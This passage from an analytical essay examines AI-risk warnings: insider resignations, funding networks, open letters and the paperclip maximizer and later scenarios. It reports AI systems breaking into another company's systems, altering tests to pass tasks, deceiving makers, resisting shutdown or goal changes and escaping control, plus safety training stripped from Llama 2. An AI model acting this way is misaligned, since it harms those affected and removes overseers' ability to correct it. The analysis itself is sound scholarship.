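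How much Coxon gave up is less clear than early reports suggested. Fortune (2026) praised him for giving up his Anthropic shares, which it thought shielded him from the charge of profiting, but he did not yet own them. Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff must stay six before their equity vests. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he could gain from his warning if such warnings make AI companies look powerful and raise their value, or lose if they bring restrictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, took a clearer financial risk. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, believing he would lose equity he already owned. OpenAI later said it would not take the equity.

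### What Coxon could know

Coxon told TIME that he left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and was not under control, not because of any single breakthrough. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he expected the pressure to race would lead to cut corners. He did not describe a secret discovery or a concealed accident, whereas Jeffrey Wigand, the former tobacco executive who spoke out in the 1990s, described things his company had done.

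Coxon's main testimony was about what his colleagues thought. In the post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that executives who chose sensible words for the press expressed fear in private. Others quickly supported his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill everyone, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it pursue the goals its makers intend). Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Benton had left Anthropic two weeks earlier to join METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as he explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, the computer scientist Cal Newport, a critic of the AI companies,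 wrote that he was more shocked by these replies, including the one from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, than by the resignation.

On 10 September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, separated what Coxon had witnessed from what Coxon was guessing. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against false stories about his career and agreed that three years at the two companies qualified him to report common thinking there. But Marcus saw little reason to think that the companies' staff understood the world beyond their technical speciality. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligent machine will kill every human has to explain why the machine would want to and how it would win what amounts to a war. Marcus wrote that he had never seen anyone in Coxon's camp explain with any sophistication how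 the machine would win, and that Coxon had so far not tried.

This distinction is useful, but some of Coxon's claims fall between its two sides. Someone who trains large models can judge better than most outsiders how fast they are improving, even if projecting the trend forward is guesswork. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is close to direct testimony, because he would know if Anthropic had one. Belief in extinction is common inside the companies, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. People often took jobs there because they already feared AI, so some of the agreement Coxon found existed before they were hired.

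Coxon gave much more attention to grounds than to conclusions. Fortune complained that his post did not say what should be done, apart from urging fellow researchers to think about their part in it and call for different conditions. In the TIME interview he went a little further and asked the leading companies to agree not to speed up the use of AI to develop its successors. The post still had consequences. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. An automated monitor run by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, logged it as *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) in its collection of AI incidents and hazards. Counts of entries in that collection therefore include warnings as well as malfunctions.

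### Robinson and Bengio

David Robinson had first-hand experience of much more of what he described. He had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, 12 of them according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October 2026, after three and a half years at the company, he announced in *The Atlantic* that he had resigned. He wrote that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, and that AI needed the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems do.

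Robinson's example was an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The two statements are compatible, since a company can improve its safeguards and still be too slow. But an inspector with access to launch schedules, staffing and test results could largely settle who is right, which no inspector could do for Coxon's prediction. Robinson's claim was also much narrower, since showing that a company is careless does not show that its products will end humanity. Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, nonetheless grouped Robinson with Coxon by introducing him to radio listeners as the latest employee to quit over AI safety.

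Five days later, Bengio (2026) tried to lengthen the series with *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He confessed that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe his research was harmless, and that he could not keep this up after ChatGPT. His confession has the same force as Hinton's regret. By making it, he also invites readers who work at the companies to suspect themselves of the same self-deception.

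Many people who share Bengio's fears have done the opposite of what he advises, taking jobs at the leading companies because they believed somebody careful should be there. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes such a move, from the largest funder of AI safety work to a company that builds the systems. If Bengio's readers followed his advice, the companies would lose some of their most cautious staff, and the public would eventually stop hearing from defectors with recent inside knowledge. Bengio also has a stake in the matter, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build trustworthy AI and could employ people who leave. LawZero has received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

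### The organisations behind the speakers

Most of the speakers who appear in the headlines draw on two decades of organised work. Three ideas unite the community behind that work: effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many of them came to think that reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction, mattered more than almost anything else because so many people might live in the future. AI safety, the effort to stop advanced AI from causing such a disaster, became the main practical project.

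Sociologists use the term "epistemic culture" for the habits and institutions through which a group produces knowledge and decides what counts as knowledge. The AI safety community has built its epistemic culture through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. A newcomer might read an argument on a forum, get advice from 80,000 Hours (a career service linked to effective altruism), and win a grant to write a paper that the next newcomer reads. Student groups at Stanford, Harvard, MIT and other universities run introductory courses on AI safety, some with money from the same donors who fund the research. Donors have also paid for fellowships that place people with technical training in congressional offices. This money helped the early theorists' successors gain access to officials, which the theorists lacked when they began.

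Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that these researchers escaped some of academia's faults by working outside universities, and perhaps lost some of its strengths. They could study a possibility that few academic departments would have supported in 2005. But if grant-makers, forum readers and paper reviewers all share an assumption, they are unlikely to catch a mistake in it.

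The largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which spends mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Marcus guesses that people warning of AI doom have received close to a billion dollars altogether, perhaps more. AI companies spend many times that every year. Open Philanthropy also granted $30 million to one of those companies, OpenAI, in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in another, Anthropic.

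A week after Coxon resigned, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel used these connections against him in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). Goertzel reports that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college of "political technology" that has reportedly taken effective-altruist money. He also reports that Coxon received about $20,000 in 2022 from a scholarship programme funded by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, though he concedes that the figure is unconfirmed. Goertzel sees Coxon as a believer who joined the industry and timed his departure, rather than an ordinary programmer frightened by his own work.

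Part of this is plausible. *Who is Jacob Coxon* reports that he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, so his fear came before the job, and his resignation is poor evidence that working on AI makes neutral observers alarmed. His earlier fear does not affect his account of what colleagues said, which Hubinger confirmed. Goertzel suggests that a network orchestrated the publicity, but his only evidence is the grants, the timing and Coxon's stated wish to keep explaining the risks to the public.

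### Whose interests count?

Coxon's critics saw his interests as a reason to doubt him. Some critics of the companies go further and treat every insider's warning as advertising, as in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Huamani (2026) reports that Coxon denied this. People who say the danger is small also have interests. A developer who persuades legislators that AI is safe avoids the cost of regulation. Goertzel leads a project to build human-level AI and would have to stop if those calling for a halt succeeded. Galanos points to a less obvious motive among researchers in symbolic AI, the older tradition of programming machines with explicit rules. They remember the "AI winters", when funding dried up after earlier promises failed, and have reason to dislike extravagant claims about what AI will do.

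In an introduction to a 2024 journal issue on AI and power, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what computer scientists can say in their main publications. For *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed contributors to the issue, some of whom examined the AI safety community just as critically. If these critics are right, money may have pushed the published debate towards alarm on some questions and reassurance on others.

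People on each side also tend to attribute their opponents' beliefs, but not their own, to motives. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats doubt about AI risk as a condition to be cured, classifying its kinds, looking for its root causes and proposing ways to reduce it among AI researchers. Goertzel, from the other side, similarly traces Coxon's fear to a scholarship and a social circle.

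Whether people held a belief before they had a motive to promote it is a better test of self-interest than whether they have a motive now. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were predicting disaster long before there were AI products that their predictions could help sell. Hubinger worked on the danger at Yudkowsky's institute before he joined Anthropic, so his Anthropic salary cannot have caused his belief, though it may affect his view that the company is trying its best. LeCun doubted the danger while he worked for Meta and still doubted it after he left to start his own company. Executives are harder to judge this way because many of them founded or joined their companies already believing that AI was both dangerous and enormously valuable, and they have had both reasons to talk about it ever since.

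## What do open letters and joint statements do?

Open letters put many people's authority behind one claim, but they combine the signers' reputations more than their knowledge. Nobody is an expert in every field that bears on a prediction of AI catastrophe, and a letter signed by experts from many fields can seem to solve this problem. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence warning about human extinction. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signers people who wrote the standard AI textbooks and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. But each of them signed the whole sentence, and a climate scientist's name adds little evidence about AI.

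A letter also gives reporters an event to cover when its argument is old. The Future of Life Institute's first letter on AI, released in January 2015, contained no new findings, but *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) lists 13 outlets that covered it, including the BBC and CNBC.

Letters can also make an opinion safer to state. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, thought even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers", because many of their colleagues voiced such fears only in private. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The preamble to the center's *Statement on AI Risk* offers "common knowledge" as the remedy, meaning that people know what others think and know that the others know it. The center first showed its one-sentence statement to a few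 eminent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, and staff at several AI companies signed afterwards. Employees who knew that Hinton had signed took less of a risk by signing too.

Unlike a survey, an open letter cannot show how many of the signers' colleagues disagree. Scott Alexander's list of worried researchers has the same limitation. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That is better evidence of opinion in the field than any letter, though it still depends on who chose to answer.

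### From research priorities to a prohibition

The open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was so mild that almost anyone could sign it. It recommended research to ensure that AI systems do what people want, and mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky signed it, and so did the sceptics Yann LeCun and Ben Goertzel. The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which the Future of Life Institute drew up with participants at a conference in California, do mention "catastrophic or existential risks". But they call only for efforts to address these risks that are "commensurate with their expected impact", which someone who expected no impact could also accept.

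The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the "Pause letter", called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, which would have cost the companies money. If the labs would not stop, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. It cited risks ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among more than 1,100 early signers (Fortune, 2023), but few people from the leading labs signed.

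The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 mainly sought protection for AI company staff who raise concerns about the technology's dangers. Its 13 signers, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, listed human extinction among those dangers. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism and to set up anonymous channels for reporting risks. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports their complaint that companies had retaliated against people who spoke out. Thirteen signers were enough because they were testifying about their own workplaces.

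In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute again demanded a halt. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform all humans at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) came from employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automating AI research could speed progress beyond human control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing that progress.

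| Text | Sponsor | Length | Main request | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities letter (January 2015) | Future of Life Institute | About 450 words | Research on making AI robust and beneficial | 11,251 |
| Asilomar principles (2017) | Future of Life Institute | 23 principles | Cooperation on safety, shared benefits, planning for risks | 5,720 |
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Future of Life Institute | Nearly 600 words | Six-month halt to training the largest models | 31,810 |
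| Extinction sentence (May 2023) | Center for AI Safety | 22 words | Making the risk a global priority | More than 350 at launch |
| "Right to warn" (June 2024) | Current and former AI company staff | Four principles | Protection for staff who raise concerns | 13 |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Future of Life Institute | 30 words | Prohibition until two conditions are met | More than 134,000 |
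| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | AI company staff | About 155 words | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | 1,171, later more |

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction sentence, which required nothing of their companies. None of them signed the Pause letter or the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. The 2025 statement still collected by far the most names, because its sponsor opened it to the public and recruited well beyond the industry, including clergy and politicians of left and right.

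Even a short demand leaves room for interpretation. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a signer, as saying that the proposed prohibition is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The same press release shows how a sponsor can inflate support. In the sponsoring institute's poll, 5 per cent of Americans supported the existing unregulated development of AI. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence", although only 64 per cent said that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe.

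### The 2023 sentence

The May 2023 "Statement on AI Risk" reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." In Best's terms, its grounds are the words "the risk of extinction from AI", without the usual typifying example or statistic. The sentence takes this risk for granted, so a reader who argues about how high a priority it deserves has already accepted that it exists.

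The warrant is the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Three years after Covid-19 appeared, few readers needed persuading that governments should prepare for pandemics, and the comparison extends that judgement to AI. The comparison also supplies examples, which the grounds lack. The conclusion is that reducing the risk should be "a global priority", but it doesn't require anyone in particular to act. The word "alongside" leaves open whether AI matters more or less than the other two dangers.

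Each detail the drafters left out removed a reason not to sign. Because they named no mechanism, a person who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could join one who feared that AI systems would seize power. They also gave no probability. Yudkowsky said in Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* that the statement sounds true both to people who think the problem is more or less under control and to people who expect AI to kill everyone by default. He called it "a tent large enough to include me". Nor did the drafters propose a policy. Hendrycks told Roose that a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message". Altman wanted the government to license the largest systems, while Yudkowsky wanted to stop their training, so any specific remedy would probably have lost one of their signatures.

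The environmentalist Bill McKibben gave Fortune (2023) another reason: the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier, and he hoped it might deal with one such challenge in time.

A signature on this sentence therefore shows very little about what the signer expects, since someone could sign it believing the chance of extinction is 1 per cent or 99 per cent. But its 22 words contain little that a signer could privately disagree with, so the list is fairly good evidence that several hundred people thought the risk worth serious attention. The Pause letter is nearly 600 words long and gives signers more to disagree with privately.

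### Why people signed the Pause letter

The institute's staff wrote the Pause letter after consulting Russell, Yoshua Bengio and several heads of AI organisations. The other signers first heard of it when someone asked them to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). That spring two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, tried to find out what the signers had meant by signing. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails and spoke with 21 signers. People without time for an interview could fill in one of two short forms, which asked them to rate statements such as "I believe that an AI Moratorium will happen".

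Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some thought it was the wrong remedy. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist who had also signed the 2015 letter, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Most participants did not expect the apocalypse that parts of it warned about.

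The signatories wanted AI development to slow down and thought a public statement would help. Some hoped it would give cautious companies an excuse to hold back, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. They worried mostly about propaganda, fraud, lost jobs, emotional dependence on chatbots and the growing power of a few companies. A minority feared extinction, including the programmer James Koppel, who argued that even a 1 per cent chance of it was reason enough not to build powerful AI.

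Struckman and Kupiec describe their sample as exceptionally small and openly biased. They wrote the paper for a university course, and about three quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute. Early signers whom the institute had approached personally may also differ from the thousands who added their names online. The study still shows that some well-informed people signed while rejecting much of the text, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of belief in catastrophe. It cannot show what share of all signers feared extinction.

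*Pacing the Frontier* published signers' comments beside their names, which made differences in their reasons easier to see. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while an Anthropic employee stressed the liberties of the free world. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies and governments might need to coordinate.

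### False names and unwilling sources

A letter that relies on reputations is vulnerable to false signatures. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reports that the early list of signers for the Pause letter included the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and LeCun, who publicly opposed the letter. Altman's name also appeared, which made him seem to be asking his own company to stop. The institute told Pirate Wires' *Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that it had removed Altman's name and tightened its checks, but the name reappeared. It later said that someone had shared the letter before the planned release and that people had maliciously added false names. For the extinction statement two months later, the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signer by email or personal contact.

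Some of the researchers whom the Pause letter cited also objected. The first paper in the letter's footnotes, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, criticizes large language models for biased data and environmental costs, among other harms. Its listed authors, including the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, published a reply. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but called its talk of powerful digital minds hype that distracted from the harm companies were already doing to people. The institute answered that it also cared about present harms and that the two concerns were compatible. Many of the signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed would have agreed with much of the critics' case. For example, Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the treatment of Kenyan content moderators.

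Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, made a different objection to the extinction sentence. She told Fast Company that the executives who signed it had the power to stop, and that she would believe it was more than "theater" when they quit or unplugged their data centres. The usual reply is that a company that stops alone loses ground to less careful rivals. That explains why an executive might sign and carry on, but it does not excuse inaction on steps that would put a company at little disadvantage. In his comment on the 2026 letter, Schulman urged the labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

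Opponents have also used open letters. In July 2023 more than 1,300 people signed a letter from the British Computer Society calling AI a force for good, not a threat to humanity. People also treat missing signatures as meaningful. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in its press release that no leader from Meta had signed its statement, and Willison (2026) noted Anthropic's absence from a letter about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

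### What happened afterwards

The clearest evidence of a letter's influence is an official text that quotes it. In 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution endorsing the Asilomar principles and reproducing all 23. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI in her annual address to the European Parliament. Neither the resolution nor the speech required any company to change what it did.

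The effects of these letters and statements on funding and policy are harder to trace. Musk announced his gift for AI safety research four days after the institute publicised its 2015 letter, but he had attended the conference that produced the letter, and the conference may have influenced him more. Governments were already interested before the extinction statement appeared. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden earlier that month, and Altman had testified to the Senate. The statement may still have made it easier for officials to speak of extinction at Bletchley Park in November.

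No leading lab announced a pause in response to the Pause letter. In May 2023 Google said it was training Gemini, which it later presented as stronger than GPT-4. Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as compliance and complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. Peter Reiner, one of the signers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought the companies had slowed down but admitted that nobody could know how fast they would otherwise have gone. The institute claimed that UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had used the letter to press its members to act on the AI ethics principles they had adopted in 2021.

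The influence of the "right to warn" letter is easy to overstate. OpenAI had already promised in May 2024, after press reports, not to enforce its non-disparagement agreements. In 2025 California passed a law protecting AI company employees who report catastrophic risks, but a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 had included similar protections, and its sponsor had introduced that bill four months before the letter.

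The letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Fortune (2026) reports that this incident appeared to have spread alarm inside and outside the labs, so it could explain both the letter and the official attention that followed. The signers asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, but ABC7 New York overstated this request in its headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The day after the letter's release, Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

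Eight weeks later, in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations for "pacing" and coordination but asked for practical solutions. By then Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and Bengio had addressed the Security Council, and either event could have influenced the leaders at least as much as the July letter.

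## What did the paperclip maximizer and later examples teach people to fear?

The one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction contained no typifying example. For most of the previous twenty years, people who warned about AI had used a peculiar one, a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips. By 2025 they were also telling detailed stories about the near future and describing AI systems that misbehaved in tests.

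Claims-makers choose an example to show that a problem is serious, but audiences also take from it an idea of who is to blame and what would help. In *Rhetoric in Claims-Making*, Best (1987) studied the American campaign about missing children, which used "horrific examples" as part of its evidence. The best known was Adam Walsh, a six-year-old abducted from a Florida department store in 1981 and murdered. Most missing children had run away or were with a parent. But a murdered child suggests a predatory stranger, and the campaign put photographs on milk cartons, which do little for a teenager who has left a violent home. In *Images of Issues*, Best (1989) argued more generally that the way claims-makers typify a problem shapes how policymakers and the public respond to it.

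According to *Making Social Problems*, a textbook chapter, a good example usually has a blameless victim and a villain. The paperclip story has no villain, because the machine has no malice and its programmers mean well.

### What the machine was meant to show

Nick Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximizer in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, while listing ways in which superintelligence would differ from earlier inventions. One difference was that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might be content to serve humanity forever, or it might want only to make as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, Bostrom imagines that well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal, and the machine turns the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

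In that paper, Bostrom wanted designers to give the first superintelligence philanthropic goals. He concluded that they should build it with great care but "as soon as possible", because it could protect humanity from other dangers such as nanotechnology. Campaigners have since used the paperclip maximizer to argue for a halt to development.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out the two ideas behind the paperclip maximizer story. One of them, the "orthogonality thesis", is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could be very skilled in this sense and use that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach. If the thesis is right, people can't reassure themselves that a very clever machine would also be wise or kind.

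The "instrumental convergence thesis" is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has reason to keep running, because it will make fewer if someone switches it off. It also has reason to stop people from editing its goal, to become more intelligent, to improve its technology, and to gather matter and energy. Bostrom deals with people in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Even a modest goal might not limit the machine. If its goal were to make only 32 paperclips, it could keep using resources to check that it had made them correctly, as long as the checking didn't set back any other goal it had.

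Both theses have limits that retellings tend to omit. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, including minds that nobody may ever build. Convergence depends on circumstances, since a machine may gain nothing by expanding if it has equally powerful rivals or no easy way to gather resources. Bostrom also thought it would be easier to give an AI a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than humanlike values. Later critics have attacked this claim more effectively than either thesis.

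### Two accounts of its origin

Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that, as far as he knows, the paperclip maximizer was his idea. On 11 March 2003, he mentioned an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips in a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Germany almost five months later, but he must have written it some time before. Ough recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that the two men often corresponded. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on other matters but doesn't credit anyone for the paperclips. Yudkowsky remembers writing an earlier and fuller message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but nobody appears to have done so.

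They also disagree about the lesson. In Yudkowsky's version, the builders try to give the machine a sensible goal that has nothing to do with paperclips, but it learns a different one, which it can satisfy most efficiently by making tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips. Researchers call this an inner alignment failure, meaning that the system has not learned the goal its makers chose. In an outer alignment failure, the system learns their goal faithfully, but the goal is bad. More careful instructions might prevent an outer failure but would not help if the system does not learn the goal they describe.

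Some of Yudkowsky's allies have tried to correct the public version. A wiki used by AI safety researchers now has an entry called *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. Its edit history shows that an editor replaced a reference to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom with one to Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. The entry also used to state as fact that inner failure was the original lesson, but now attributes this claim to Yudkowsky. The popular reading, which he calls a misunderstanding, is a fair reading of Bostrom, who blamed a design mistake and told readers to be "careful about what we wish for".

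### Retellings and a game

Bostrom added the factory later, in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he described an AI that manages a factory's production and has the goal of making as many paperclips as it can. Ough attributes this version to the 2003 paper, in which no paperclip factories exist until the machine builds them. In other retellings, a paperclip company stumbles on the first true AI. These changes make a better story because an ordinary business instruction ends the world, but they also put the blame on a careless order.

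Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein's paperclips*, a reposted press article, keeps the point that AI need not have humanlike motives. But it says the AI "decides" to amass paperclips, which implies that the AI chose its goal, and the title recalls a creature that turns on its maker. Bostrom's machine has the same goal from the start, so it never turns on anyone.

In October 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game in which the player is the AI. The player begins by clicking a button to make one paperclip at a time, then buys machines, computing power and the trust of the human owners. Eventually the player releases hypnotic drones that end human control, takes the planet apart and sends self-copying probes into space. The game is mostly text and numbers, and it barely mentions humanity's disappearance. Players discover instrumental convergence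 for themselves, because they want money and computing power only to make more paperclips. However, the game doesn't explain how a machine might come to have such a goal, since players are given it by the rules.

### The objections

The obvious objection is that the story is absurd, since nobody would build such a machine, and one clever enough to take over the planet would realise that its makers had not wanted this. The orthogonality thesis answers the second point, because a machine could understand exactly what its makers meant and still have no reason to care. The absurdity was also useful, because if the goal were curing cancer or winning wars, readers would argue about whether it justified the harm. But a ridiculous example is easy to dismiss, and readers who see that nobody will build a paperclip maximizer may wrongly conclude that there is nothing else to worry about.

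A more technical objection is that the paperclip maximizer resembles an older kind of AI. The forum post *What to think of the Paperclip Maximizer thought experiment 21 years later?* describes a time when reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a score, seemed the best route to powerful AI. A program rewarded for speed might find a bizarre way to move fast that its designers had not foreseen. Language models instead start by learning to predict text, which teaches them a great deal about what people mean by their requests, so a chatbot asked to help sell more paperclips writes a marketing plan.

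This objection is strong against the factory version, in which the machine takes its instructions literally, but weaker against Yudkowsky's version, because a system that understands a request may still have learned other aims. The contrast has also faded since 2024, as companies have trained language models with much more reinforcement learning. Some of these models have cheated on programming tasks, for instance by altering the tests meant to check their work.

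Critics also complain that the story jumps from a goal to a ruined planet without explaining how a computer program would defeat armies. Gary Marcus makes a similar complaint about Jacob Coxon's camp. Bostrom did suggest that a superintelligence would invent advanced weapons and might talk its keepers into releasing it, but he assumed it would have these powers and did not show how it would get them.

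The usual reply to the charge of absurdity is that a thought experiment illustrates a principle and does not forecast anything. Philosophers who ask whether to divert a runaway tram, for example, are not predicting tram accidents. This answers the charge, but if the story only illustrates what could happen in principle, it is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Anyone who wants a law passed because of the story needs other grounds.

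### From paperclips to bombs

Even on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, writers turned towards more concrete dangers after ChatGPT's release. Researchers collected posts tagged AI risk or alignment from the year before the release and the year after. They first read a small sample closely and found two ways of writing about danger. "Abstract" posts were philosophical arguments about future machines that might destroy humanity on their own initiative. "Tangible" posts drew on tests of existing systems and mostly concerned people who might use them to make malware or bombs.

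The researchers then wrote 32 sample sentences of each kind and used software to measure how closely each of 884 posts resembled them. A post's score depended mainly on its closest match. To check the results, three people classified 40 posts by hand. Any two of them agreed about 80 per cent of the time before all three discussed the posts and settled on an answer for each. The software matched 85 per cent of those final answers.

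Tangible posts rose from 28.5 per cent of all posts before ChatGPT to 39.5 per cent afterwards. When the researchers excluded posts that the software had classified with low confidence, the average post still moved towards the tangible end by 0.41 standard deviations, a moderate shift. The change around the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 was smaller, at 0.29, and was no longer statistically significant under stricter exclusions. After ChatGPT, about six posts in ten were still about abstract dangers, such as the paperclip maximizer, rather than tangible ones, such as bombs.

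The method probably exaggerates the shift. One of the sample sentences for tangible risk mentions ChatGPT, which nobody could have done before it existed, so some of the change may be in vocabulary. The researchers also concluded that most authors wrote about both kinds of danger, because 94 per cent had posts in both groups under the loosest scoring. That is hard to believe, since the 454 authors wrote only about 900 posts and anyone who posted once cannot have posts in both groups.

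The turn to bombs still matters because it introduces a human villain and a different remedy. The researchers' example of a tangible post was a report by people who had spent less than $200 removing the safety training from Llama 2, a model that Meta lets anyone download. A reader frightened by that report might want to stop companies from releasing such models, but that would do nothing about a machine with the wrong goals in a company's own data centre.

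### Stories with a plot

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story with a dated timeline about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research while China tries to catch up. After OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest system is deceiving them, the story splits into two endings. In one, the company races on and AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, though a small group of people ends up with enormous power. The plot includes rivals, a deadline and a moment when somebody could have chosen differently, so it also shows how the catastrophe might be avoided.

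*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers' control and eventually wipes out humanity. Training leaves Sable with aims its makers never intended, without anyone giving it a foolish order. Yudkowsky thinks people missed this lesson in the paperclip maximizer example.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect events to follow the plot of their story. They argue that one can be sure a chess master will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. *AI 2027* was meant as a serious attempt at forecasting, so it cannot be defended as only an illustration, and readers can check it against events.

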